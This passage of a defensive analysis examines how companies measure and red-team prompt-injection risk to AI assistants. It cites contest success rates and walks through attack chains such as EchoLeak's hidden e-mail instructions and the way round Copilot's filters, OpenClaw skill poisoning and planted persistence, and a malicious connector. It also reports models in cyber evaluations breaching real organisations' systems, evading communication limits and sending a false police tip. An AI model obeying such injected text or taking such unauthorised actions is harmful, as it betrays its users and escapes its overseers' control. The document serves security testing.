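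Participants' skill also varied. The 50 most active people in the indirect-injection contest made about 88% of the attempts, and the average success rate includes many attempts by beginners. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An attacker without that information would probably succeed less often. But because the rates average over novices and experts, they are not an upper bound for an expert, who might do much better than 0.5% even against Claude Opus 4.5.

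The prize money was also small, at less than $3 per success in the 2025 contest and less than $5 in the later one. The fraud group in the accounts-payable scenario stands to gain $150,000 from one success. It would have reason to spend weeks on a single company, whereas a contestant who got stuck could move on to an easier target.

*APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest closer to payment fraud, in which people messaged a payment agent to try to make it send money to a forbidden recipient. An authorisation layer stood between the agent and the payment. The hardest of the five levels carried a $5,000 prize, which nobody won in 853 recorded attacks. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.35%, but people sent several per session, so the bound is higher.

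An unclaimed prize doesn't show whether the model or the layer around it stopped the attacks. To find out, a team can replay the same attacks without the layer, as *APort Vault* does. The food manufacturer could do the same on a copy of its system, recording what the assistant would have paid if no clerk had to approve its proposals.

### Which rates still hold

CAISI's 81% figure is for a model from October 2024. It isn't a reliable estimate for an assistant that runs on a newer model, because developers have since trained their models to resist this kind of attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, that fixed attacks had stopped working on new leading models by mid-2025. Replayed attacks from Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against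 recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

Figures from July 2026 show a similar improvement, along with large differences between developers. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. If every attempt against Sol had had the same, independent chance of success, the rate after 15 attempts would have been about 38%, so the successes were probably concentrated in the easier scenarios, as in CAISI's study.

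Kurakin and colleagues then show that a low score on existing attacks does not guarantee that a model is robust. They built an attacker from several teams of AI agents. Each agent proposes texts, tests them on the target, and can read other agents' notes and see the best candidates so far. This attacker could reliably trick models that had looked robust in the public contests, and it became more successful when stronger models drove the agents. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, which anyone can download and run, were remarkably easy to trick.

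Google DeepMind has no obvious interest in making Gemini look weak, which makes the finding more credible. But the researchers switched off Google's protections around the model, so they did not show that a Google product would fail in the same way. They also chose random, mostly harmless actions as the attacker's goals, such as getting an agent that had just booked a tutoring session to record someone's vital signs. The experiment therefore tests whether the model obeys text it should treat as data, but not whether it would refuse a request that looked like fraud.

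The older success rates no longer apply to the newest models, but adaptive attacks still outperform fixed ones after two more years of training. The gap may also have become harder to measure. Kurakin and colleagues note that most adaptive attackers can't be reproduced because their developers, worried about misuse, share neither the code nor the attacking model. A company that wants to know how its assistant would fare against adaptive attacks has to build such an attacker, hire one or recruit skilled people.

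Old attack success rates also remain relevant wherever old models are in use. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), another study from November, tested attacks hidden in documents that a model uses to write compliance paperwork. On average, the attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o, and between 83.8% and 89.7% against three small open-weight models.

The type of attack also mattered. Attempts to override Sonnet 5's instructions never succeeded, and three other types succeeded at most 5% of the time. Those four rates average 2%, so other types of attack must have succeeded far more often to produce the mean of 10.7%. Attacks meant to falsify the paperwork succeeded against GPT-4o in every trial. This matters to buyers because a false account number in a routine proposal is more like falsified paperwork than an open command to ignore the rules.

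Low rates can also come from the test itself. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports an attack success rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but warns that a spending limit cut the model's runs short. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to do harm. Across all models, an AI judge counted 19.6% of runs as compromised and fixed checks counted 15.4%, so the choice of grader changed the average by about four percentage points.

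### Whether models recognise a test

A test may contain cues that a real attack would lack, such as invented company names, a nearly empty mailbox or a malicious request with no plausible purpose. A model that detected these cues might act more cautiously than it would in real use, or less cautiously if it treated the situation as a game, and either change would make the measured rate wrong.

The contests provide only indirect evidence on this. Dziemian and colleagues based their coding scenarios partly on transcripts of real programming sessions, while the other scenarios relied more on simulated tools and purpose-built web pages. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in the coding scenarios, 3.1% when the agent operated a computer screen and 4.8% when it used other tools. The researchers suspect that the realistic transcripts resembled material from the models' safety training. If they are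 right, artificial scenarios made the attacks look easier than they would be in practice. But the coding scenarios also involved different harmful actions, and participants chose where to concentrate their attacks, so realism may not explain the lower success rate.

One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts telling the model it was in a simulated environment with a control panel. Together they succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This shows that a false claim about being in a simulation can help an attack, but not that models detect tests unaided. The imitation control panel may have been the main reason the texts worked. Overall, attempts that used a simulation, game or fictional story succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly above the contest's average.

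Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for the injected requests, which addresses a related problem. If an injected request is plainly criminal, a model may refuse it because it recognises the crime, even though it would have obeyed the same hidden text with an ordinary request. A benchmark made up of overtly criminal requests, such as ransom notes, could therefore overstate how well an assistant would resist a polite notice about a new bank account.

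When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this distorts an enterprise system's measured attack success rate more than it distorts a comparison between two versions of the system. If test cues make the model equally cautious with and without a new filter, the test can still show that the filter helps. The cues also don't affect controls that ordinary software enforces, such as the food manufacturer's change queue, or the clerk, who never sees what the model read.

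The accounts-payable team could check for this problem by running the same attacks on two copies of the assistant, one with invented suppliers and one with a year of real correspondence, and comparing the rates. Its marker code, HERON-17, may be a cue because few genuine invoices call for such a code in a reference field. Some runs should therefore omit the code and rely on the marker account alone. The team should also try hidden text that claims to be part of an authorised security exercise, since a criminal could write the same thing.

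### From a comparison to one company's rate

Small experiments can be enough to choose between two models. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an instruction placed in an agent's first tool result succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with GPT-4o mini and in none of 20 with Claude Haiku. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a difference that large would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such experiments. But the 95% interval for Haiku's own rate runs from 0% to 16.1%, which is too wide for a finance manager to use in planning.

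More trials would narrow the interval for those scenarios, but a company's scenarios are different. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest between attacking and defending programs and includes a baseline test of one model, with 50 attempts in each of 21 scenarios. The success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios and below 20% in nine, including three where no attempt succeeded. An organiser could therefore make the same model look very strong or very weak by choosing among these scenarios.

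Suppose the food manufacturer's assistant ran on the model from CAISI's study, and the company's other guesses stayed the same (20 e-mails a year, half delivered, a fifth of proposals approved). With the 11% rate from the standard attacks, the company would expect one diverted payment every four and a half years (20 × 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.22 a year). With the 81% rate from the new attacks, it would expect about 1.6 a year. The two estimates use the same model and differ only because of how much effort the criminals make.

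The company could improve on both figures by running adaptive attacks on a copy of its own assistant that try to make it use a false bank account. It would then have an attack success rate for its own model, tools and type of loss, at the level of effort its red team could manage. It would still have to guess how many fraudulent e-mails arrive each year and how much effort attackers put into them.

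## Incident reports and surveys of organisations

The food manufacturer's red team can't measure how many criminals will attack the company's assistant or how hard they will try, so the company needs other evidence. Incident reports describe what real attackers did, and surveys collect organisations' accounts of which systems they run and how they protect them.

ATLAS marks each case study as an Incident, meaning a real attack, or an Exercise, meaning a demonstration. MITRE's July 2026 file has 26 case studies numbered from AML.CS0042 to AML.CS0067, and seven of them are incidents. None of the seven describes an outsider hijacking a company's assistant with instructions hidden in something it read. The closest is unfinished malware that contained a prompt injection for AI-based malware scanners. Check Point, the security company that found it, tried the injection on several models without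 success. None of the 26 cases involves a diverted payment.

The demonstrations are different. Many of them use exactly the kind of hidden instruction that the accounts-payable scenario depends on.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal a company's data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one e-mail. They told Microsoft privately. Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the CVE list of publicly known software flaws. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

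Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call this the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. "Real-world" fits the product, which thousands of businesses were using, but the attack was a demonstration with no known loss, and ATLAS marks it as an Exercise.

MITRE divides the attack into 12 steps. The attacker words the instructions as ordinary business text (LLM Prompt Crafting and LLM Prompt Obfuscation), surrounds them with material that Copilot is likely to look up (Retrieval Content Crafting), and e-mails the result to an employee (Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application). Copilot then indexes the message (RAG Poisoning). When the employee later asks a question, Copilot retrieves the e-mail and follows the instructions (the Triggered form of LLM Prompt Injection).

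Copilot then gathers confidential text from the employee's files and mail (Data from AI Services). It puts that text in the URL of an image in its answer and does not mention the e-mail (LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation). When the program displaying the answer tries to load the image, it sends the text to the attacker (LLM Response Rendering).

The attack is "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the e-mail or follow a link. But it only works if the employee asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the e-mail, so an attacker can't know how many of the messages they send will work.

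The last part of the chain is an ordinary web security problem. Loading pictures from unknown addresses leaked information long before language models existed, and Copilot had a rule against it. The researchers got around the rule by using a Microsoft service that it allowed. They also had to get past a detector for injected instructions and a filter that removed outside links from answers. A red team could have tested the link filter and the address rule without a successful prompt injection, by giving the display program a prepared answer and checking whether it contacted an outside server.

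An attacker can exploit EchoLeak without a login and only has to get an e-mail delivered. The fraud group in the accounts-payable scenario starts from the same position, but it wants the assistant to change a record rather than leak one.

### SesameOp

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a real attack that the company's incident-response team investigated in July 2025. Spies had been inside an organisation's network for several months. They had installed web shells, which are small programs on internal servers that run an attacker's commands, and had loaded malicious code into Microsoft programming tools. Microsoft did not disclose who the victim was, how the spies got in or what they took.

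One of the attackers' programs, which Microsoft named SesameOp, fetched encrypted commands from an OpenAI account and posted the results back to it. The program used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, only to relay these messages. OpenAI found that the account had not used any of its models, and disabled the account.

The attack therefore contained no AI-specific step in the usual sense, and it did not require the victim to have an AI system. The ATLAS entry lists only one step, passing messages through an AI service, under Command and Control (AI Service API, AML.T0096), and names the Assistants API as the target. Its summary mentions the months of conventional intrusion, but a team that built a scenario only from the listed step would leave that intrusion out.

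SesameOp still matters to a company that has approved an AI service, because traffic to that service no longer looks strange. Microsoft suggests searching network records to find which programs on each computer contact OpenAI. A red team can easily turn this into a test by having a harmless program with no reason to use AI contact the approved service every hour for a week, then recording whether anyone asks about it.

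### Four OpenClaw cases in ten days

OpenClaw, originally called ClawdBot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging accounts and other services. Researchers published four attacks on it between 25 January and 3 February 2026, and MITRE issued its investigation on 9 February. The investigation and its announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), call the attacks incidents, but ATLAS marks all four as exercises, and none involved a reported loss.

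In the earliest case, a researcher searched the internet for OpenClaw control pages and found hundreds, some with no login. The pages exposed passwords and keys for other services, which the agent stored in plain text. He could also prompt the agent to run commands. Apart from that last step, the same can happen with any unprotected administration page online.

The same researcher then published a poisoned "skill", an add-on that extends what the agent can do. MITRE's investigation reports more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. According to the ATLAS file, he had inflated the count with a script to make the skill look popular, and 16 people ran it in the first eight hours. He used his access only to warn them. The agent asked users for permission before running the hidden command, but the web address in the request resembled that of the official skill registry. This is a concern for anyone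 who relies on a clerk's approval, although nobody recorded how many users refused.

In the third case, a victim clicked a link to a page whose script stole the agent's access token, switched off its requests for confirmation, and ran commands on the computer, all without prompt injection. ATLAS lists nine steps in the attack, and only Modify AI Agent Configuration is specific to AI. MITRE had not yet settled on mitigations for that technique or for two others in the chain, Malicious Link and Escape to Host. A team could still reduce the risk by updating the software and checking who can change the agent's settings.

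The security company HiddenLayer used hidden instructions throughout its 18-step demonstration of an attack on the agent OpenClaw. The attack began when a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page. The page made the agent run a script, which added text to a file that OpenClaw reads at the start of every conversation. After that, the agent checked the researchers' server for new commands whenever its user said hello.

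The evidence from these cases can't support MITRE's proposal to use recurring techniques to find the most likely vulnerabilities, and maturity as a proxy for the likelihood of attack. Two companies and one individual chose what to attack, partly for novelty, so the techniques that recur are popular with researchers but not necessarily with criminals. The recurring steps are still useful as chokepoints, where one control can stop several attacks.

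OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026) is the project's own threat model. It combines ATLAS with data-flow diagrams, much as the accounts-payable team did. The version 1.0 draft is dated 4 February, the day after HiddenLayer's demonstration.

### An e-mail connector that copied everything

The Postmark case is the best documented recent loss in the ATLAS file that involves a company's agents. Postmark, which delivers e-mail for businesses, had not claimed the obvious name for a connector between its service and AI agents. An attacker registered that name and published a connector that worked properly. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released an update that added a hidden recipient to every message. Koi Research reported the theft in September 2025.

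MITRE lists nine steps, of which the important ones are Impersonation, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (turning a trusted tool malicious), AI Agent Tool Poisoning and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The agents sent the e-mails their users had asked for, and the connector's code made the copies, so the attacker didn't need to deceive a model. A company could have tested its assistant against thousands of prompt injections and still had its e-mails copied. The number of victims is unknown, and the OpenClaw skill is a good reason not to estimate it from downloads.

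In July 2025 an intruder altered an official extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, so that it would start the assistant with a prompt telling it to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version to users, but a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The ATLAS summary explains this, but the list of steps under it ends with the assistant deleting the resources, so anyone who counted harm from the steps alone would record deletions that never happened.

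### Checking the catalogue backwards

The table lists the techniques inferred to be missing from ATLAS a month before each discovery or attack, to help judge whether a team using ATLAS then would have written a scenario with the same chain. The inference relies on technique numbers, which MITRE appears to assign in the order it adds techniques. Numbers 89 and 90 date from October 2025, so higher numbers are at least that recent.

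| Case | Catalogue date | Could a team have written the outline? | Missing from ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | December 2024 | Yes, from indirect prompt injection, listed since 2023 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (number 93) |
| SesameOp | June 2025 | Only with ATT&CK, which already covered commands sent through legitimate web services | AI Service API (96) |
| Postmark | August 2025 | Only as a general supply-chain attack | Rug Pull (109) and Tool Poisoning (110) |
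| OpenClaw, malicious link | January 2026 | Mostly, with ATT&CK for the conventional steps | Probably Escape to Host (105) and two kinds of exploitation (106 and 107) |
| OpenClaw, web page | January 2026 | Yes, up to the point where the agent takes orders from a server | Probably the use of an agent for command and control (108) |

EchoLeak does best, and not only because of ATLAS. Zenity had already shown in 2024 that an e-mail could steer Copilot's answers. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, all of which a team could have checked for in Copilot in an afternoon.

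The outline would not have told the team how to get past Copilot's three defences, which was the hard part of Aim Labs' work. A less skilled team with the right scenario could easily have tried ten e-mails, seen the detector stop them all, and reported that Copilot was safe.

The trifecta would have been less useful to the food manufacturer. Its assistant can't send anything to an outsider, so it doesn't meet the third condition and looks safe from data theft. But the fraud doesn't require that ability, because the clerk and the payment software carry out the remaining steps.

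### Why hindsight flatters the catalogue

A check against the current catalogue would give a much better result, because MITRE uses new entries to describe old attacks. The EchoLeak case study entered ATLAS on 30 June 2026, more than a year after the flaw became public. All 12 of its steps now have matching techniques, and at least one of those techniques was not yet in ATLAS when Aim Labs found the flaw.

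MITRE added some techniques to the catalogue because of the very attacks they seem to predict, including seven from the OpenClaw investigation alone. The food manufacturer's supply-chain scenario has the same problem. It is the Postmark attack with account numbers in place of e-mails, and it uses techniques that MITRE added well after that theft. With the August 2025 catalogue, the team would have had to think of the delayed update unaided.

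Checking a known attack against even an old version of the catalogue overstates the catalogue's usefulness, because the person checking already knows the route. The LLM Prompt Injection entry is broad enough to fit most attacks on assistants, and it is easy to pick the right entries and put them in order once the attack is public. The team in December 2024 did not know the route. It might have written 20 plausible scenarios and had money to test two, so whether it would have chosen to test the EchoLeak outline matters more than whether that outline was among the 20.

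To test its scenarios fairly, a team has to compare them with cases published after it wrote them. It could write and rank the scenarios using a specific dated version of ATLAS, lock the file, and make the comparison a year later. Someone who did not write the scenarios should judge the matches, using rules fixed in advance. The team should also count the scenarios that matched no case, though some of those attacks may have happened unnoticed.

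The ATLAS file allows one rough check of whether a scenario based on a past incident anticipates later ones. Suppose a team had read about EchoLeak in June 2025 and written a general scenario in which an outsider's message makes an assistant hide private data in a web address. That September, by ATLAS's dating, the security company Radware demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT, getting round OpenAI's existing restrictions on how ChatGPT could build web addresses. The scenario would therefore have applied to at least one more product. But researchers read each other's work, so their next demonstration is easier to predict than a criminal's next target.

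### What incident counts measure

The available counts of attacks on AI systems are too inconsistent to supply an attack rate for the food manufacturer's loss estimate. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis of 500 attacks, attributed to an ATLAS dataset, and another of 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. ATLAS had at most 68 case studies in July 2026, so the 500 must be a count of something else. Krawczyk and colleagues also caution that such figures cover only a subset of attacks, since many go unreported.

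The AI Incident Database is much larger but covers a wider subject, including a fatal accident with a self-driving car. As of March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports for each. Counting reports would therefore give more weight to incidents that the press covered more. The AI Vulnerability Database is closer to security, but Krawczyk and colleagues found only ten public reports in it: five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. The lack of reports from 2024 does not mean that AI systems had no weaknesses that year.

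A definition of AI harm can also exclude every case in this section. The harm taxonomy of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires a harmed party, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. EchoLeak and the OpenClaw demonstrations have no known harmed party. SesameOp and the Postmark connector had real victims, but ordinary code did the damage in both cases. A company using this definition might count no AI harms and still have good reason to check its connectors.

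A single well-documented case is more useful than any of these totals, because it proves that a route exists and shows which defences failed, though it can't show how many attackers have tried that route. The cases above suggest that researchers tend to target the model, while attackers have mostly gone through software and accounts. This pattern is weak, because there are only seven incidents and hidden instructions are hard to notice afterwards. It still justifies testing the connectors and service accounts as well as the model, since the added tests take little extra work.

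### What practitioners report

Surveys and interviews reach organisations that have never published an incident. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample is too small to represent industry as a whole. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the problem existed before chatbots made it visible.

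*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, is closer to scenario building. Every published attack assumes that the attacker can see or change certain things, such as the training data. The researchers compared these assumptions for the six most studied attacks with how 271 industry practitioners said they used AI. All six threat models applied to some systems in practice, but research often assumed access to information that outsiders seldom have.

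This supports writing down what the attacker knows and can reach before choosing techniques, as the accounts-payable team did. The six attacks, which include data poisoning and model theft, target a model or its training data, both of which a company can keep out of reach. But an assistant that reads incoming mail gives any stranger the access that indirect prompt injection requires, so the same evidence does not show that attacks on today's assistants are unrealistic. EchoLeak, for example, assumed little more access than a real attacker would have.

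The respondents were also individuals describing their own work, and a developer may not know what the security department tests. People interested in the subject are more likely to answer. Both studies collected their answers before agents were common in offices, so neither can show how many companies red-team their agents in 2026.

Even a current survey would have trouble estimating how often attacks succeed, because companies can report only the attacks they notice. Suppose 271 randomly chosen companies are asked "Has an attacker hijacked your AI assistant in the past year?" and all of them say no. By the formula for failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the share of companies that would say yes is 1.1%. But if only one victim in five notices, the share actually hijacked could be as high as 5.5%. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many victims notice.

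Questions about practice are easier to answer accurately if they are specific. A company that once ran a list of jailbreak prompts may well answer yes to "Do you red-team your AI systems?" It would be more informative to ask when the last test took place, whether it included the assistant's tools and accounts, and what the company changed as a result. Another useful question is whether the company keeps the full text its assistant receives. Without that record, it would have little chance of discovering an attack like EchoLeak.

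## Reports from live red-team exercises

A few organisations have published accounts of their own tests, which are more detailed than survey answers. One of the largest is from Microsoft, whose AI Red Team, set up in 2018, released a white paper on its generative AI work in January 2025. According to Microsoft, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%. About three-quarters of the products therefore involved a model with other software around it, which is also what a company deploys.

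### Microsoft's tests of its own products

Microsoft's team describes each attack in five parts: system, actor, methods, weakness and impact. The system is the whole product under test. The actor, the person the team imitates, may be a criminal or an ordinary user who means no harm. The team labels the methods with ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques where it can. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the result, such as higher permissions.

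For the food manufacturer's accounts-payable assistant, the actor would be the fraud group and the impact a diverted payment. The weakness is that the clerk relies on a summary from a model that has already read the attacker's e-mail. A tester might list prompt injection as the weakness, but that is a method. Identifying the clerk's reliance on the summary suggests a remedy, which is to give the clerk a source of information that the e-mail can't affect. Microsoft's scheme has no place for a success criterion or the number of attempts, so it is better for describing a finding than for planning a test.

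In one of the paper's cases, the team tested an application that used generative AI to process video. The application included an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, that was vulnerable to server-side request forgery. An attacker could upload a crafted file that made the server send requests to internal systems outsiders can't reach. The attack didn't involve deceiving a model, and the usual fix is to update and isolate FFmpeg.

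In another case, a model that accepted both images and text had much weaker safeguards when the team wrote harmful instructions on an image than when it typed them. This matters to the food manufacturer because many invoices arrive as scans. If its team tested all six wordings only as typed text, it would learn little from 60 failed attempts about whether the same words would work in an image.

Neither attack was technically difficult. Academic researchers often attack models with gradients, which are calculated from a model's internal numbers and show how to change an input to get a different output. Calculating them requires white-box access. The white paper argues that real attackers seldom need gradients, because a handwritten prompt or an old software flaw is often enough. The team had made a similar point in a 2024 BlueHat India talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative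 AI Applications*, which ranked traditional security failures above prompt injection. One of its examples was login credentials in Copilot's source code.

### What companies leave out

The white paper describes five cases from more than 80 operations. Microsoft chose them to illustrate its lessons, so readers can't tell from them how often simple attacks work. Readers would also need to know how many attacks the team tried, how many failed, and how many operations found nothing serious. The paper doesn't give the cost of an operation either, which a company would want to know before setting up its own team.

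Microsoft's team could also talk to a product's developers and request changes, which are advantages most customers lack. The team tests for offensive and biased output as well as security flaws, so its count of operations includes more than security tests.

Microsoft 365 Copilot was among the products that Microsoft's team named in its 2024 talk. In January 2025, Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw in it. The team may not have tried this attack route, or the product may have changed after the test, but testing by an experienced team did not keep a serious flaw out of the product.

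In December 2025, OpenAI reported that it had trained a model to find attacks on the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. In one attack, the user's inbox contained an e-mail with hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the e-mail and sent the user's employer a resignation letter. The example follows the attack from the e-mail to the harm, as a threat scenario should.

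Companies have good reasons to withhold attack texts and details of unfixed flaws, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of days a test took or the share of operations without a serious finding. Publishing those figures would make the accounts much more useful to other testers.

For flaws that nobody can fully fix, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the general weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. The food manufacturer could then close the finding "hidden text in a scanned invoice" after adding a filter, but keep the class "the model may obey text in supplier documents" open. A manager who saw only the closed finding might think the problem had gone away.

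Results also vary between organisations, so a good result at one is weak evidence about another. In *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, Geller (2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran two simulated attacks with very different outcomes.

### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have the most developed practice of building scenarios from intelligence about attackers. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with a common framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes threat-led testing compulsory for the financial firms that regulators select. These firms must normally test the live systems behind their critical or important functions at least every three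 years.

A threat-intelligence provider studies the bank as an attacker would, works out which groups might target it, and proposes scenarios. A separate group of testers turns these into a detailed plan and then attacks. This separation makes it harder for testers to choose only the attacks they are good at.

A small control team inside the bank and the regulator's test managers know about the test. The control team manages the risks and can halt the test. The bank's defenders don't know about it, so the test also measures their response. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together so the defenders can learn about steps they missed.

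Under the detailed DORA rules, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login, so they can test the later defences. A leg-up is an assumed breach in the middle of an exercise, so the testers have to record it.

Under DORA's rules, the bank chooses at least three scenarios, one of which may concern a plausible future threat instead of a documented one. The bank could use that option for the accounts-payable scenario, which a provider that looked only at past crimes might never propose.

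A test can cover an AI assistant that supports one of the bank's critical or important functions. If the assistant runs on another company's model, that company may have to take part, and DORA allows several banks to test a shared provider together. It is unclear how often any of this happens. Regulators publish common weaknesses but keep the individual reports confidential, and no public CBEST or TIBER-EU report appears to describe an attack on an AI assistant. The schemes are therefore good evidence of how to organise a realistic test, but not of how banks' assistants perform in one.

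A food manufacturer is unlikely to pay for a 12-week exercise. It could still ask someone outside the red team to write the scenario, and limit how many people know about it.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Live exercises are realistic because they use real systems, so a mistake can hurt real people. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that models undergoing cyber evaluations had entered real organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned actions in runs with live internet access.

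These accidents happened in tests of how well models can hack, not in red-team exercises on enterprise assistants, so they don't show how often such exercises go wrong. Testers of hacking ability often reduce or switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, which makes these tests more dangerous.

Four developers (those three and OpenAI) disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation between July and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the total at more than 80 and estimates that about half reached an outside party. The outside parties included Australia's Medicare portal and 15 systems that installed a malicious software package. These counts come from one person and depend on what the developers noticed and chose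 to disclose.

Anthropic mainly blamed its testing software and operations. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the test machines were connected to the live internet. But the models' instructions described an offline simulation, so attacking a server looked like part of the exercise.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which the test's designers had meant to keep from communicating, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

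The accounts-payable team could make similar mistakes on a smaller scale. The IT department might build the copy of the assistant from a backup that still contains the live service account's password. A test proposal would then appear in the real change queue, where a clerk might approve it. If the team used an agent to write and send the attacks, that agent might e-mail the real packaging supplier to get an invoice to imitate.

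Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that no one detected it for 72 days.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such accidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where developers test models. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

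The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If the food manufacturer's assistant obeys the hidden text and proposes the wrong account, this is not a control incident, because the assistant followed an attacker's instructions. It would probably be a control incident if the team's attacking agent broke into a supplier's server that nobody had told it to touch.

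TechRadar criticises the definition for excluding prompt injection, and therefore many of the attacks that worry companies with deployed agents. This is a fair warning against using the document as a complete guide. But other NIST guidance covers attacks by outsiders, and separating them from an agent's own departures from its task has some value because the remedies differ. For example, a better filter for incoming mail would not restrain the team's attacking agent.

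Many of the practices belong in the rules of engagement for the accounts-payable test. The table gives invented entries for what the scenario's test card left out.

| Matter | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | Signed by the finance director; written consent from the model provider |
| People who know | Treasurer, head of security, company lawyer and the red team |
| Permitted targets | Shared mailbox, assistant, records store, change queue and test supplier |
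| Forbidden targets | Real suppliers, the bank, and employees' private phones and accounts |
| Automated attackers | On the copy of the assistant only |
| Network | The copy can reach the model provider and one server that the team controls |
| Accounts on the copy | Passwords expire after a day unless the team renews them |
| Who can stop the test | The treasurer or the head of security, without giving a reason |
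| Automatic stop | Marker account appears against a real supplier, or anyone uses a decoy login |
| If the test reaches an outsider | The lawyer phones them the same day |

The model provider's consent matters because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, many providers' usage policies don't protect good-faith security research. A provider that saw dozens of prompt injections from one customer might suspend the customer's account during the test.

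### What the precautions cost in realism

The most obvious loss is access to forbidden targets. A criminal could write to the real packaging supplier, obtain a genuine invoice and copy its layout, but the team isn't allowed to. The company can instead give the team a genuine invoice and record this as a leg-up. The supplier's accountant is harder to replace. Even if the supplier agrees to take part, the clerk's call is no longer a fair test if the accountant expects it.

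A network allowlist names the only addresses a system may contact. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. A strict allowlist would have prevented many of the accidents caused by unintended internet connections. But if the live assistant can reach the whole internet and the test copy can't, an attempt to send data to a stranger that fails in the test will succeed in real use.

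Suppose hidden text makes an assistant try to send company data to an outside address in 20 of 100 runs, and the allowlist blocks every attempt. A report of "0 successes in 100" would be misleading. The team should either add its own server to the allowlist to stand in for the attacker's, or count each blocked request as a success. According to the National Law Review, the October practices include preserving an agent's rejected actions and tool calls. These records are meant to help investigate accidents, but they would also let a red team find the 20 attempts.

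Test accounts keep the team away from real money and data. The agencies also recommend giving agents only the access they need. If the team followed this advice when building the copy, it might remove a permission that the live assistant has but shouldn't, such as write access to the supplier file, and the test would then miss the system's most important flaw. The copy should have the same permissions as the live assistant, but only over invented records.

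Short-lived passwords create a similar problem. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026 on testing agents' cyber abilities, lists them among its key actions. They limit the damage if an agent or an outsider obtains one. But a test password that expires overnight can't be used to simulate a criminal who steals a year-long password from a live system and returns six months later. If the scenario includes a stolen password, the team can issue a new one at the point where the criminal would return.

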